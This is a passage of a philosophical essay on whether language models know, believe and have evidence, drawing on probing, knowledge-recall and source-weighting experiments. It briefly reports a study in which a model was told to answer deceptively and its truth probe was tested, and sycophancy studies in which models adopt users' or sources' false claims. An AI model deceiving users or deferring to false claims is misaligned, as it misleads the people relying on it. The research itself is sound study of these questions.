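The most recent challenge is that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones at 0.96 on the same scale. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89.

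The model leaned towards "yes" in every case, but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a stronger lean before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, without access to hidden states. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

This explanation does not carry over to the results in *Inside-Out*. Adding the same amount c to every score leaves K unchanged, because

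S(a) > S(b) ⇔ S(a) + c > S(b) + c

A misplaced threshold therefore cannot explain why the probe ranked answers better than the output probabilities did. Villuri and colleagues also found that ten visible features of an answer, such as its length and format, could match or beat a probe when models wrote out their own conclusions. But those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, whereas the name of the wrong husband may look no different from the name of the right one.

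### Whether the model can use the answer

A network can contain readable information that it does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a network trained on strings of brackets. A probe could read three properties of the string from its hidden states, but removing two of them had almost no effect on how well the network did its task.

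Removing the information a probe detects is therefore a natural way to test whether the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They divided the model's activity into features and found that removing those that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. The model clearly used some of what the probe detected, but the features that mattered most to the probe were often not the ones that affected the answers. Gekhman and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results do not show whether the models use what the probe finds.

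Attempts to make models use hidden information in their answers have had mixed results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, and it recognised 65 of the 144 dangerous ones. A probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, but the best method of altering the hidden states corrected only 19 of the 79 misses. The probe's score probably exaggerates how well the model had distinguished the dangerous cases. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were dangerous, but only 12 of the 200 real patient messages were. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about 0.83.

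Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) had more success in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. Their probes were more accurate than the models' own answers by about 20 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but by less than one point on most tests of factual knowledge. Accuracy rose when they altered the hidden states so that the output followed the probe. But feeding a good classifier's predictions into the output could raise accuracy even if the model had no way of using the information on its own.

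Stronger evidence comes from models that produce the answer without a probe. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Reasoning brought out correct answers to simple factual questions that the models almost never reached without it. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think.", its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 per cent, against 20.6 per cent with no reasoning. The filler contains no facts, so the extra correct answers must have drawn on what the model had already stored.

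Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same pattern in much larger models. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. In models built for it, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. In a summary of this work, Calderon and Yona (2026) add that reasoning recovered only 5 to 15 per cent of facts that were not encoded, which suggests that it mostly retrieves answers rather than just improving guesses.

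These experiments used different models from *Inside-Out*, so we cannot assume that reasoning would bring out the answers that the *Inside-Out* models never gave in 1,000 attempts. This matters for the capacity-tendency account because someone who drops six balls on most attempts may still be able to juggle them, but if they drop them all 1,000 times, we would want other evidence that they can.

The verdicts below therefore depend on whether anything other than a probe can elicit the answer. They assume that the answer is true and that the model learned it from a reliable source.

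| View | Only a probe finds the answer | The model gives the answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional belief | Probably neither knows nor believes, because the information is not available to endorse | Knows and believes; answering at once masks the belief, as panic masks Kate's |
| Capacity-tendency | Does not know, because it cannot use the information | Knows, but does not believe if it seldom uses the information |
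| Factive state | Probably does not know, because storing information is not yet an attitude to a proposition | Knows and therefore believes, if it has attitudes to propositions at all |
| Ability | Does not know, because the fact cannot be its reason for anything | Knows, if the fact can guide what it does; whether it believes remains open |

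## Whether a language model knows or only stores information

On the ability account, a model that reaches the right answer by reasoning may know it, even if we cannot tell whether the model believes it. This would be a convenient result, because philosophers disagree so much about belief in machines. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes it as "highly controversial" whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions, or can assert anything. The argument for crediting models with knowledge anyway runs as follows:

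1. Some language models have learned many facts from reliable sources and can use them to guide what they do.
2. Anything that can use a fact in this way knows it.
3. So some language models know many facts.
4. Something can use a fact in this way without believing it.
5. So we can say that some language models know many facts, and leave open whether they believe anything.

Premises 2 and 4 together imply that something can know a fact without believing it. This contradicts the entailment thesis, as long as "believe" has the same meaning throughout.

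### The same premise used in two directions

Hofweber and colleagues consider a rival argument that starts from the same claim, that language models know many facts. On this argument, knowing something requires believing it, so language models also believe many things.

Hofweber and colleagues find the argument too simple, because it confuses what a model knows with what we can learn from it. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, and tracks in the snow let us work out which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A model might likewise know none of the information we can read off it.

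This objection challenges the claim that models know things, so it threatens step 3 as well as the rival argument. But premise 1 requires more than carrying information. The snow does not behave differently after a fox crosses it, and a dictionary cannot use its entry for "fox" to correct its entry for "vixen". A chatbot that has learned that Burundi lies south of Rwanda can use this to plan a journey or find a mistake in a pupil's map. The objection shows that we can get correct answers from something that knows nothing, which a defender of premise 2 can accept.

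A sceptic can run the rival argument backwards. Language models have no beliefs, and to know is to believe, so language models know nothing. Let K be the claim that a model knows something and B the claim that it believes something. Both arguments rely on the entailment thesis:

- from K ⇒ B and K, we can infer B
- from K ⇒ B and not-B, we can infer not-K

Which argument we should accept depends on whether we have better grounds for saying that models know things or for denying that they believe anything, and the thesis does not settle that. The sceptic's grounds must also count against the kind of belief that knowledge requires. For example, if someone denies that models have beliefs because models feel no conviction, that is a reason to deny that they know things only if knowing requires a feeling of conviction.

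### What philosophers said in 2024

In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, which had 105 respondents, 54 per cent of the philosophers said that language models do not know anything, 11 per cent said that they do know things, and 35 per cent gave neither answer.

These figures do not show that the philosophers who denied that models know things did so because models lack beliefs. They could also have denied it because models lack justification or seem too much like dictionaries. The survey is also from 2024, and language models have changed a great deal since then.

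Fierro and colleagues also asked about particular definitions of knowledge, and 84 per cent of the philosophers rejected the one based on Williamson's work, on which a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". This result is very weak evidence about support for knowledge-first epistemology, because the definition counts too much as knowledge to be Williamson's own view. If a model gave one user 1920 as the date of a treaty and gave another user 1921, it could count as knowing both answers. Williamson holds that all truths are compatible with one another, so the model knows at most one of them.

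### How training might produce beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues think that some models may have beliefs because of how they were trained. In a model trained only to predict text, accuracy is at most a means to that end, but rewarding truthful answers can make truth a goal in its own right. Connecting a model to a camera could also do this, by making its internal states respond to what is in front of the camera, as could training it on text that developers selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the purpose of the states is what matters.

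Human evolution creates a difficulty for this argument. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and had children, and true beliefs were only a means to that. If accuracy that serves another end cannot make truth the standard for a model's internal states, we may wonder how truth became the standard for ours.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) makes a similar comparison between evolution and training. A toad has perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. According to one family of theories, these states represent such objects because responding to them helped toads catch flies. Training keeps whatever weights improve a model's predictions, so a model could likewise come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict text.

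Hofweber and colleagues could answer that animals act on their beliefs and often suffer when those beliefs are false. A model that only predicts text does no worse for representing the world falsely if the text contains the same errors. This difference is real, but it does not apply to an agent trained on whether its plans succeed.

### The bare model and the system around it

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan argues for scepticism in more detail. He imagines that Alice asks Bob, and then a simple chatbot called BOT, which country is south of Rwanda. Both correctly answer Burundi. Alice might naturally say that they both knew, but Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

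He distinguishes the bare model, which is the network and its trained weights, from the system built around it. The system manages the conversation and places each question inside a suitable script, while the bare model only estimates which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to end a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would mean knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

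Shanahan is right that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is, but a model could know both. It might predict the word "Burundi" because it represents where Burundi is. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object that people who call models "just" next-token predictors do not specify or substantiate the crucial capacities models supposedly lack.

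Shanahan argues that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood because it cannot check its words against anything outside itself, whether by looking, asking someone or consulting a book. In his view, it stores knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

A prisoner in a locked cell cannot check where Burundi is either, but she still knows where it is. Shanahan can accept this because he thinks having any beliefs about the world requires a general ability to update them in light of evidence from the world, not an ability to check each one. The prisoner has that general ability, even if she has little chance to use it in her cell.

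The system as a whole might also have knowledge. Shanahan says it at least makes sense to credit a whole system with beliefs, although he denies that BOT has any. He finds the idea more compelling for a system that regularly consults a reliable website, and less problematic for one that checks its descriptions of pictures and learns from its mistakes. But he is cautious even about a robot that does household tasks, because it uses language in such a limited way.

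Shanahan last revised the paper in February 2023. Coding agents can now run a program, see that a test has failed, and correct what they said about the program. This looks like updating on evidence. Shanahan thinks anything with beliefs "in its fullest sense" would have to share a way of life with us, and these agents still do not. But that sounds like a condition on thick belief, and an agent may not have to meet it to know that a test failed.

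The distinction between model and system also clarifies the comparison to a dictionary. A file of weights on a disk is very like an encyclopedia because it does nothing with the information it contains, but a running system that uses the same weights to plan a route through Burundi is much less like one.

Whether language models are agents also depends on whether we mean the bare model or a system built around it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers introduced terms such as "instrumental knowledge" to avoid conflating the abilities of AI systems with human states of mind. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject even this term, partly because it implies that language models are agents when they are only models. A weather model, for example, can forecast rain without knowing that it will rain. This argument is reasonable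 for a bare language model but less convincing for a system that reads the forecast and moves a wedding indoors.

Shanahan also disagrees with Hofweber and colleagues about how much difference it makes to train a model on human ratings. He thinks it makes little, because the model still estimates which words come next, but now gives more weight to words that raters would approve of. He suggests that with an astronomical number of raters and enough time, developers could produce much the same model from ratings alone, and he concludes that the finished product matters most.

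Hofweber and colleagues think the purpose of the training matters too. Two networks could have identical weights even though one was trained only to predict text and the other was rewarded for telling the truth. They would answer every question the same way, but on this view only the second could have beliefs. Some philosophers will accept this, since we often say what a thing is for by looking at its history. But it would mean that we could never tell whether a model has beliefs just by testing its behavior or examining its internal activity.

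### Good evidence of representation, less of action

Goldstein and Levinstein look at two things that most theories of belief require, internal representations and dispositions to act. They collect five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation:

- The system's internal states carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in recognisable ways.
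- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arose through some process of selection, such as evolution.

Tracks in the snow meet the first condition, but they do not meet the second, because they do not make the snow do anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. The researchers did not describe the rules or the board. They could still use a probe to determine from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

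The model might have kept only a record of the moves, from which the probe worked out the board. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predictions about the next move changed too. They had also chosen one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did just as well on those games.

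Other researchers have suggested that this model relies more on thousands of narrow rules than on a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that some of their conditions can be met by degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. Still, the Othello experiments make it hard to argue that a language model can only store text. They support the part of premise 1 about learning and using facts, at least facts about a board.

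Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. A coding agent can divide a task into steps, write and test a program, and try again when a plan fails, so it is natural to describe it in terms of beliefs and desires. But its goals come from a user's instructions, it may remember nothing from one session to the next, and its behaviour may result from a mixture of competing influences. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change how a model behaves.

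They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. They leave open whether either reply succeeds.

Some of these doubts have little to do with knowledge. A removal man who takes instructions from his customers still knows which room the piano is in. A patient who can no longer form new memories may still know what she learned at school. The doubt about instability matters more, because premise 1 is that models can use the facts they have learned. If a model used a fact only when a question had one exact wording, we could hardly say the model was able to use that fact.

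### If storing a truth is already a belief

According to premise 4, something can use a fact without believing it. Whether this is true depends on what belief requires. Based on their experiments, Buckwalter and colleagues proposed that thin belief requires only representing something as true and storing it. If this is the kind of belief that knowledge entails, premise 4 is probably false, because a model that has learned a fact and can rely on it already seems to represent it as true.

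On this view, a model that knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda also has a thin belief that it is. We can still leave open whether the model has a thick belief, which might involve sincerely affirming the fact or being surprised to learn otherwise. The relevant limits on our confidence are:

P(knows) ≤ P(thinly believes)

P(thickly believes) ≤ P(thinly believes)

Neither limit stops us from being more confident that the model knows something than that it thickly believes it. For example, someone could be 80 per cent confident that the model knows where Burundi is and only 30 per cent confident that it has a thick belief about this, as long as they are at least 80 per cent confident that it has a thin belief.

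This preserves most of what the original argument was meant to show and is compatible with the entailment thesis. But it means we can no longer leave open whether models believe *anything*, because someone who is sure that models know things must be just as sure that they have thin beliefs.

A sceptic can object that a thin belief has to represent something *as true*, but a model might represent Burundi as south of Rwanda only because it is continuing a story. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that a model with beliefs would have to mark claims internally as true or false and use these marks to decide what to say. Researchers disagree about whether current models do this.

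Hofweber and colleagues propose a way of measuring how strongly a model believes something, but it does not answer this objection. They ask the model whether p is the case. Let a be the total probability it gives to answers that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and d the total probability it gives to answers that disagree. The strength of its belief is then

cr(p) = a / (a + d)

If a is 0.72, d is 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to evasive answers, the strength of the belief is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. But we can calculate this number even for a model trained only to predict text, which Hofweber and colleagues think has no beliefs, so we cannot conclude from a high number that a model has a belief. They also point out that the method does not work for a model that can lie, and it could miss hidden knowledge for a similar reason.

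One can doubt that models have even thin beliefs, but this doubt does not support the view that they have knowledge without belief. If nothing in the model takes it to be true that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it is hard to see how the model could know that it is.

### If belief requires more than that

A defender of premise 4 may reply that storing and using information is not enough for belief. They then have to explain why knowledge requires less than belief does. Their answer will depend on why they doubt that models have beliefs, because some reasons for doubt are also reasons to deny that models know anything.

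| Reason to doubt that a model believes something | Is it also a reason to deny that the model knows it? |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the model represents the world | Yes, because a fact cannot guide a system that does not represent it |
| Its internal states are not supposed to be true | Probably, because it would be odd for knowledge to be indifferent to truth |
| It has no feeling of conviction | Not on the ability or capacity-tendency account, but perhaps for those who, like Cook Wilson, tie knowledge to conscious awareness |
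| Its answers change with the wording of the question | Only if they change so much that it cannot really use the fact |

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a further reason, from the philosopher Grace Helton. She argues that we believe something only if we ought to give it up when we get strong evidence against it, and that we ought to do only what we can do. So if we cannot give something up, we do not believe it. Developers normally fix a model's weights after training, so a user's evidence cannot change the information stored there, though the model can still accept a correction during a conversation.

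Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, if Helton is right, a model might have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The information in its weights could still guide its reasoning and actions. This is about as close as a machine could come to knowing something without dispositionally believing it.

However, Helton's premises have an awkward consequence for people. Suppose a man learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and is so sure of it that no evidence could change his mind. We would normally say that he knows this and firmly believes it. Helton would have to say either that he could change his mind after all or that he does not believe it. If the second answer seems wrong, we should not use the same reasoning to show that a model lacks beliefs.

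The capacity-tendency account better explains why knowledge might require less than belief. Suppose a chatbot says "Canberra" whenever someone simply asks for the capital of Australia, and plans official visits accordingly, but agrees with any user who insists that the capital is Sydney. It can get the capital right, but it does not consistently treat Canberra as the capital. If knowledge is an ability and belief is a tendency, we would expect this instability to threaten belief before knowledge.

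This explanation has limits. If the chatbot changed its answer at the slightest hint, we would start to doubt that it could get the capital right. A defender of the entailment thesis can also say that the chatbot has a thin belief about Canberra, which it fails to express when a user insists on Sydney.

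## What counts as a language model's evidence

When a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, whether a chatbot should stop saying "Canberra" depends on the chatbot's evidence. Philosophers disagree about what evidence is. In *Evidence*, Gardiner (2021) lists facts, beliefs, knowledge, objects and experiences as candidates, and allows that evidence may guide robots as well as people and animals. Williamson holds that a subject's evidence is all and only what the subject knows, a thesis known as E=K.

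### Why evidence might be knowledge

In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson argues from three things we do with evidence. We rule out hypotheses inconsistent with it, look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and ask how probable a hypothesis is given it.

Evidence can rule out hypotheses only if it consists of propositions, which can be true or false. The proposition that the suspect was holding a knife at midnight can contradict an alibi in a way that the knife itself cannot. Evidence also has to be true, because false evidence would be inconsistent with some true hypotheses and lead us to rule them out.

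Finally, the subject needs access to the evidence, since an undiscovered truth cannot help anyone decide anything. Williamson thinks the obvious form of access is knowledge. He sees no reason to limit evidence to what we perceive or introspect, because our evidence that the Holocaust happened consists of many kinds of historical facts.

This last step is the least secure, because a justified true belief might also give someone access to a truth. Williamson replied in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. Suppose I am watching a film of someone drawing balls from a bag, and every ball so far has been red. I justifiably believe that the next ball was red, and it was, but I do not know this yet. My evidence still seems consistent with that ball being black. If my justified true belief were part of my evidence, the two would be inconsistent.

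Critics have used similar cases against E=K. Suppose I have seen enough red balls to know that the next ball was also red. Under E=K, this knowledge becomes evidence about the ball after that, so my evidence grows even though I have watched no more of the film. *Evidence and Knowledge* (2011) defends the more cautious view that only truths can be evidence and that our evidence includes whatever we know without inference. This view allows us to deny that inferred knowledge about unseen balls is evidence.

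*Necessary truths, evidence, and knowledge* (2016) objects to Williamson's argument on different grounds. We know necessary truths, but it is hard to see how they could serve as evidence. For example, the proposition that 7 times 13 is 91 has probability 1 whatever happens, so it cannot make anything else more probable.

### Probability given everything one knows

If a subject knows k₁, …, kₙ and nothing else, then the evidential probability of a hypothesis h is

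P(h | k₁ ∧ … ∧ kₙ)

Evidential probability is different from how confident the subject is. A Holocaust denier may be certain that the Holocaust never happened, but that is not very probable even on his own evidence. Similarly, the confidence a language model expresses may differ from the evidential probability of what it says.

Anything the subject knows has an evidential probability of 1, because it is among the propositions we take as given. This probability can fall later if misleading evidence destroys the knowledge. A false hypothesis can be very probable on true evidence, as when someone skilfully frames an innocent woman by planting her fingerprints.

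Williamson warns that we cannot just add up pieces of evidence. Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. One reliable report says that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50, so the probability that it is odd is 25/26. Another says that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50, which gives the same probability. Together, the reports show that the number is 50, which is even. Two documents that each support a conclusion can therefore refute it when combined.

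### The deceived subject

The main rivals to E=K identify evidence with experiences, with justified beliefs, or with propositions that may be false. *Can Experience Fulfill the Many Roles of Evidence* (2018) discusses seemings, which are experiences whose content the person is aware of, such as when it seems to you that a dog is barking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one popular approach to probability treats a person's evidence as whatever they are certain of.

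If evidence can be false, two justified beliefs that contradict each other can both count as evidence. The total evidence then has probability 0, so calculating the probability of anything given that evidence would require dividing by zero. E=K avoids this problem because everything known is true, and truths never contradict one another.

The best-known objection to E=K concerns deception. Suppose one person sees blood on a knife, while a demon gives another person the same experience when there is no bloodstained knife. Many philosophers think the two people have the same evidence, but on E=K only the first has the evidence that there is blood on the knife. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, treats E=K as the leading example of the theories this problem threatens.

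A defender might say that both people at least know that there *appears* to be blood on the knife. Kelly answers that someone who suspects nothing may never think about appearances, and so have no belief about them. Since Williamson accepts that knowledge entails belief, someone without such a belief does not know how things appear either, and may have no evidence that there is blood on the knife. Yet their belief that there is blood on it seems more reasonable than one adopted on a whim.

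Williamson concedes that the deceived person may lack evidence, but says that their belief comes from a good disposition, the same one that gives us knowledge when we see things normally. A belief adopted on a whim comes from a bad disposition. We can therefore explain why the deceived person's belief is more reasonable than the whim without saying that the evidence for it is better. Schellenberg (2013) takes a middle position, on which the deceived person and someone who really sees something both have evidence from their experience, but the one who sees has additional evidence.

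In *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*, Turri tested whether people share the philosophers' reaction. Participants read about Victor, who seems to be looking at a fox. When there was a fox, 79 per cent said he had good evidence for thinking so. This fell to 29 per cent when there was no fox, and to 28 per cent when Victor was a brain in a vat and a computer was producing his experiences. Another group compared an ordinary man with a brain in a vat, and nearly 80 per cent said the man had better evidence.

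Participants were about equally unlikely to blame Victor in all three versions. Turri suggests that philosophers who find the evidence equally good may only be noticing that the deceived person is blameless, which fits with Williamson's reply. The question about Victor offered only two answers, that he "has good evidence" or "only thinks he has good evidence", and the second is tempting once we know he is wrong. The direct comparison did not have this problem.

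These results undermine the claim that E=K conflicts with common sense about deception. They do not show that evidence has to be known, since views that require evidence only to be true could explain them too. Williamson also does not think a theory of evidence has to match every detail of how we use the word.

### Training text, stored facts and the prompt

A language model's answers depend on its training text, the facts stored in its weights, the user's prompt, and any documents that it or the system around it retrieves. According to E=K, these give the model evidence only to the extent that they give it knowledge.

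The training text is usually better seen as a source of the model's knowledge than as its evidence. An adult who has forgotten her school atlas can still know where Burundi is, but the atlas is no longer part of her evidence. Similarly, a model usually cannot identify which documents it learned something from.

A fact stored in a model's weights is evidence if the model knows it. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model had no evidence that the tower was there, however consistently it said so. If evidence can be false, it might have had some.

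A claim in a prompt is different from the fact that the prompt contains it. A model could know that a user has written "The capital is Sydney", and that fact would then be part of its evidence, but the claim itself could not be, because it is false. The same distinction applies to retrieved documents once the system has added them to the model's input.

A document that nobody has retrieved is not part of the model's evidence, but the model may still be at fault for not looking for it. Williamson describes a recruiter who reads the CVs of candidates from a favoured group carefully and only glances at the rest. He may know everything he believes, and his choice may fit his evidence, but he should have gathered more evidence. An AI agent that stops searching as soon as it finds a page that agrees with its draft makes a similar mistake.

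### A memo about a closed bridge

Suppose a delivery company uses a model to plan routes, and the prompt includes a memo saying that a bridge is closed. Given everything else the model knows, the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.1. If the bridge is closed, such a memo will appear with probability 0.9, and if it is open, with probability 0.2. Let C be the proposition that the bridge is closed and M the proposition that the memo says so. By Bayes' rule,

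P(C | M) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

The memo more than triples the probability that the bridge is closed, but the bridge is still probably open. If the model's evidence includes C, the probability is 1. A second memo changes the probability only if its author did not simply copy the first.

| What the model learns | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|
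| Nothing more about the bridge | 0.1 |
| A memo says that it is closed | 1/3 |
| A memo says so, and someone has made a copy of it | 1/3 |
| Two independent memos say so | 9/13, or about 0.69 |
| The bridge is closed | 1 |

Current models can do this sort of calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on invented kinds of protein so that they could not rely on memorised facts. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler problems. When they could also run code, they came close in problems with no exact solution. But Bayes' rule does not determine whether the model should start from M or from C.

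According to E=K, the model's evidence is what it knows. If the bridge is probably still open given the memo, one can hardly know from the memo that it is closed, so the model should use M as its evidence. If the model instead reads of the closure in a highly reliable official feed, it may come to know C, and the probability of C on its evidence is then 1.

The model may be unable to tell whether this has happened. If hackers have taken over the feed and the bridge is open, the model does not know C, but the message may look exactly the same. Williamson accepts that we are often in no position to know what our evidence is. He gives the example of a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra and wrongly thinks his evidence includes having seen a zebra. He replies that other theories have the same problem, since it is often hard to know even what we are experiencing.

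Kelly's point about appearances applies here too. If the bridge is open, but a model goes straight from the memo to "the bridge is closed" without registering that the claim comes from a memo, then on E=K it may have no evidence for its conclusion. A model that keeps track of the claim's source still has M as evidence. How much detail M includes also matters, since a memo on official paper may support C better than an unsigned one. Williamson's *The Content of Legal Evidence* (2025) discusses how finely to distinguish pieces of evidence.

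### How models weigh what they read against what they have stored

Models very often follow a document that contradicts what they have learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by a sentence giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer 98 to 99 per cent of the time. When they had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to about 85 per cent overall and about 71 per cent for the best-known subjects.

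Without the misleading sentence, these two models answered only 52 and 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so they often had no knowledge that contradicted it. But ignorance does not fully explain the switching, because in a version where the prompt reminded the models of their earlier answers, Claude still switched on 93 per cent of the questions it had got right, and GPT-5.5 on 98 per cent.

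If a model knew who directed the film, its evidence ruled out the claim in the sentence. Reading the sentence may have destroyed this knowledge, as misleading evidence sometimes destroys ours, but a further test makes that unlikely for Claude and GPT-5.5. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, these two models followed the document only 6 to 8 per cent of the time, though DeepSeek V3 still did so 71 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.5 had evidently kept their stored answers, and may have taken the original question to be about the document's contents.

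The kind of fact the document contradicts also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models give up unchanging facts more easily than facts that often change. They should do the opposite, because a document that names a new prime minister may well be right, while one that gives a long-dead novelist a new birthplace is probably wrong.

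### Whether models respond to the quality of a source

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 false claims from different sources. The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than a user's own opinion, and followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. They deferred to the user about as much even when the prompt said only an independent grader would see the answer. This suggests they were treating the user's claim as information and not just trying to please.

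A model that resists users' suggestions may resist suggestions whatever their source. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When the suggestions came from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27 per cent, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98 per cent.

Small models can be much less discriminating. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "my dog thinks the answer is (C)". With four options, if a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

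3r / (1 − r)

When r is 0.25, this equals 1, so the hint should make no difference. When r is lower, the hint should count against the suggested answer. But small Qwen and Gemma models moved substantially towards that answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25 per cent or zero.

Recognising that a source is reliable is also different from relying on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) described two disagreeing sources to language models, then swapped the sources' track records. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both almost always say which source had the better record. The swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time, but had no overall effect on Qwen's. On E=K, if Qwen knows which source has the better record, that fact is part of its evidence even if Qwen doesn't use it. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports came from independent evidence,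 as in the copied memo case, while GPT-6 Sol hardly did, perhaps because it had already chosen based on the track records.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap when models had to combine several sources. One source in a workplace discussion gave a customer retention rate with a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. Six models nearly always detected this error when they reviewed the claim on its own. But when they combined it with three other sources, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. The 74 per cent is an average that also covers two other topics, and in one of them the models rarely detected the flaw even in isolation. Telling the models what to check did not help them tell valid figures from impossible ones, because models that gave less weight to the impossible figures generally gave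 less weight to valid ones too.

### When the extra text is irrelevant

If a passage F has no bearing on whether the bridge is closed, adding it should not change the probability:

P(C | M ∧ F) = P(C | M)

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found that older models failed a test of this kind. When GPT-3.5 read a passage that belonged to a different science question, its accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Passages from a completely different field lowered accuracy less, so the model may have been relying on text that looked relevant.

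Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent in one older model, Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by more than 25 percentage points in some newer models. Rewording the question changed how often a model gave the answer stored from its training by as much as 95 percentage points. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, but their answers depended on unrelated text and on the wording of the question, neither of which is evidence for the answer.

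### If a model knows nothing

If E=K is true, a model that knows nothing has no evidence. It cannot start from a probability of 0.1 that the bridge is closed, because that figure reflects knowledge of how often bridges close. It does not know that the memo says the bridge is closed either, so the memo cannot raise that probability for the model, although it can for us.

The rival theories do not make it much easier for a model to have evidence. If evidence is experience, a model that is not conscious has none, and if evidence is justified belief, a model without beliefs has none. Allowing false propositions to be evidence does not help unless the model has some attitude to them. If E=K is combined with the ability account of knowledge, a model could have evidence while we leave open whether it believes anything, though Williamson's own view rules this out.

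We can still criticise how a model responds to a memo, even if the model knows nothing. Williamson judges dispositions mainly by whether they tend to produce knowledge in the thinker, so his standard would need adjusting. We could ask instead whether the model's dispositions tend to give knowledge to its users. A dispatcher who knows what the memo says, and how reliable such memos are, can work out that the probability is 1/3. If the model tells her that the bridge is certainly closed, it has served her badly, whether or not it has evidence of its own.

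## Knowledge as the standard for what an AI system asserts

If a model tells a dispatcher that a bridge is closed when it is open, we can criticise the model for saying something false. Many philosophers would make a different criticism, which applies even if the bridge turns out to be closed: the model should not have said so, because it did not know. They accept the knowledge norm of assertion:

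one must assert that p only if one knows that p

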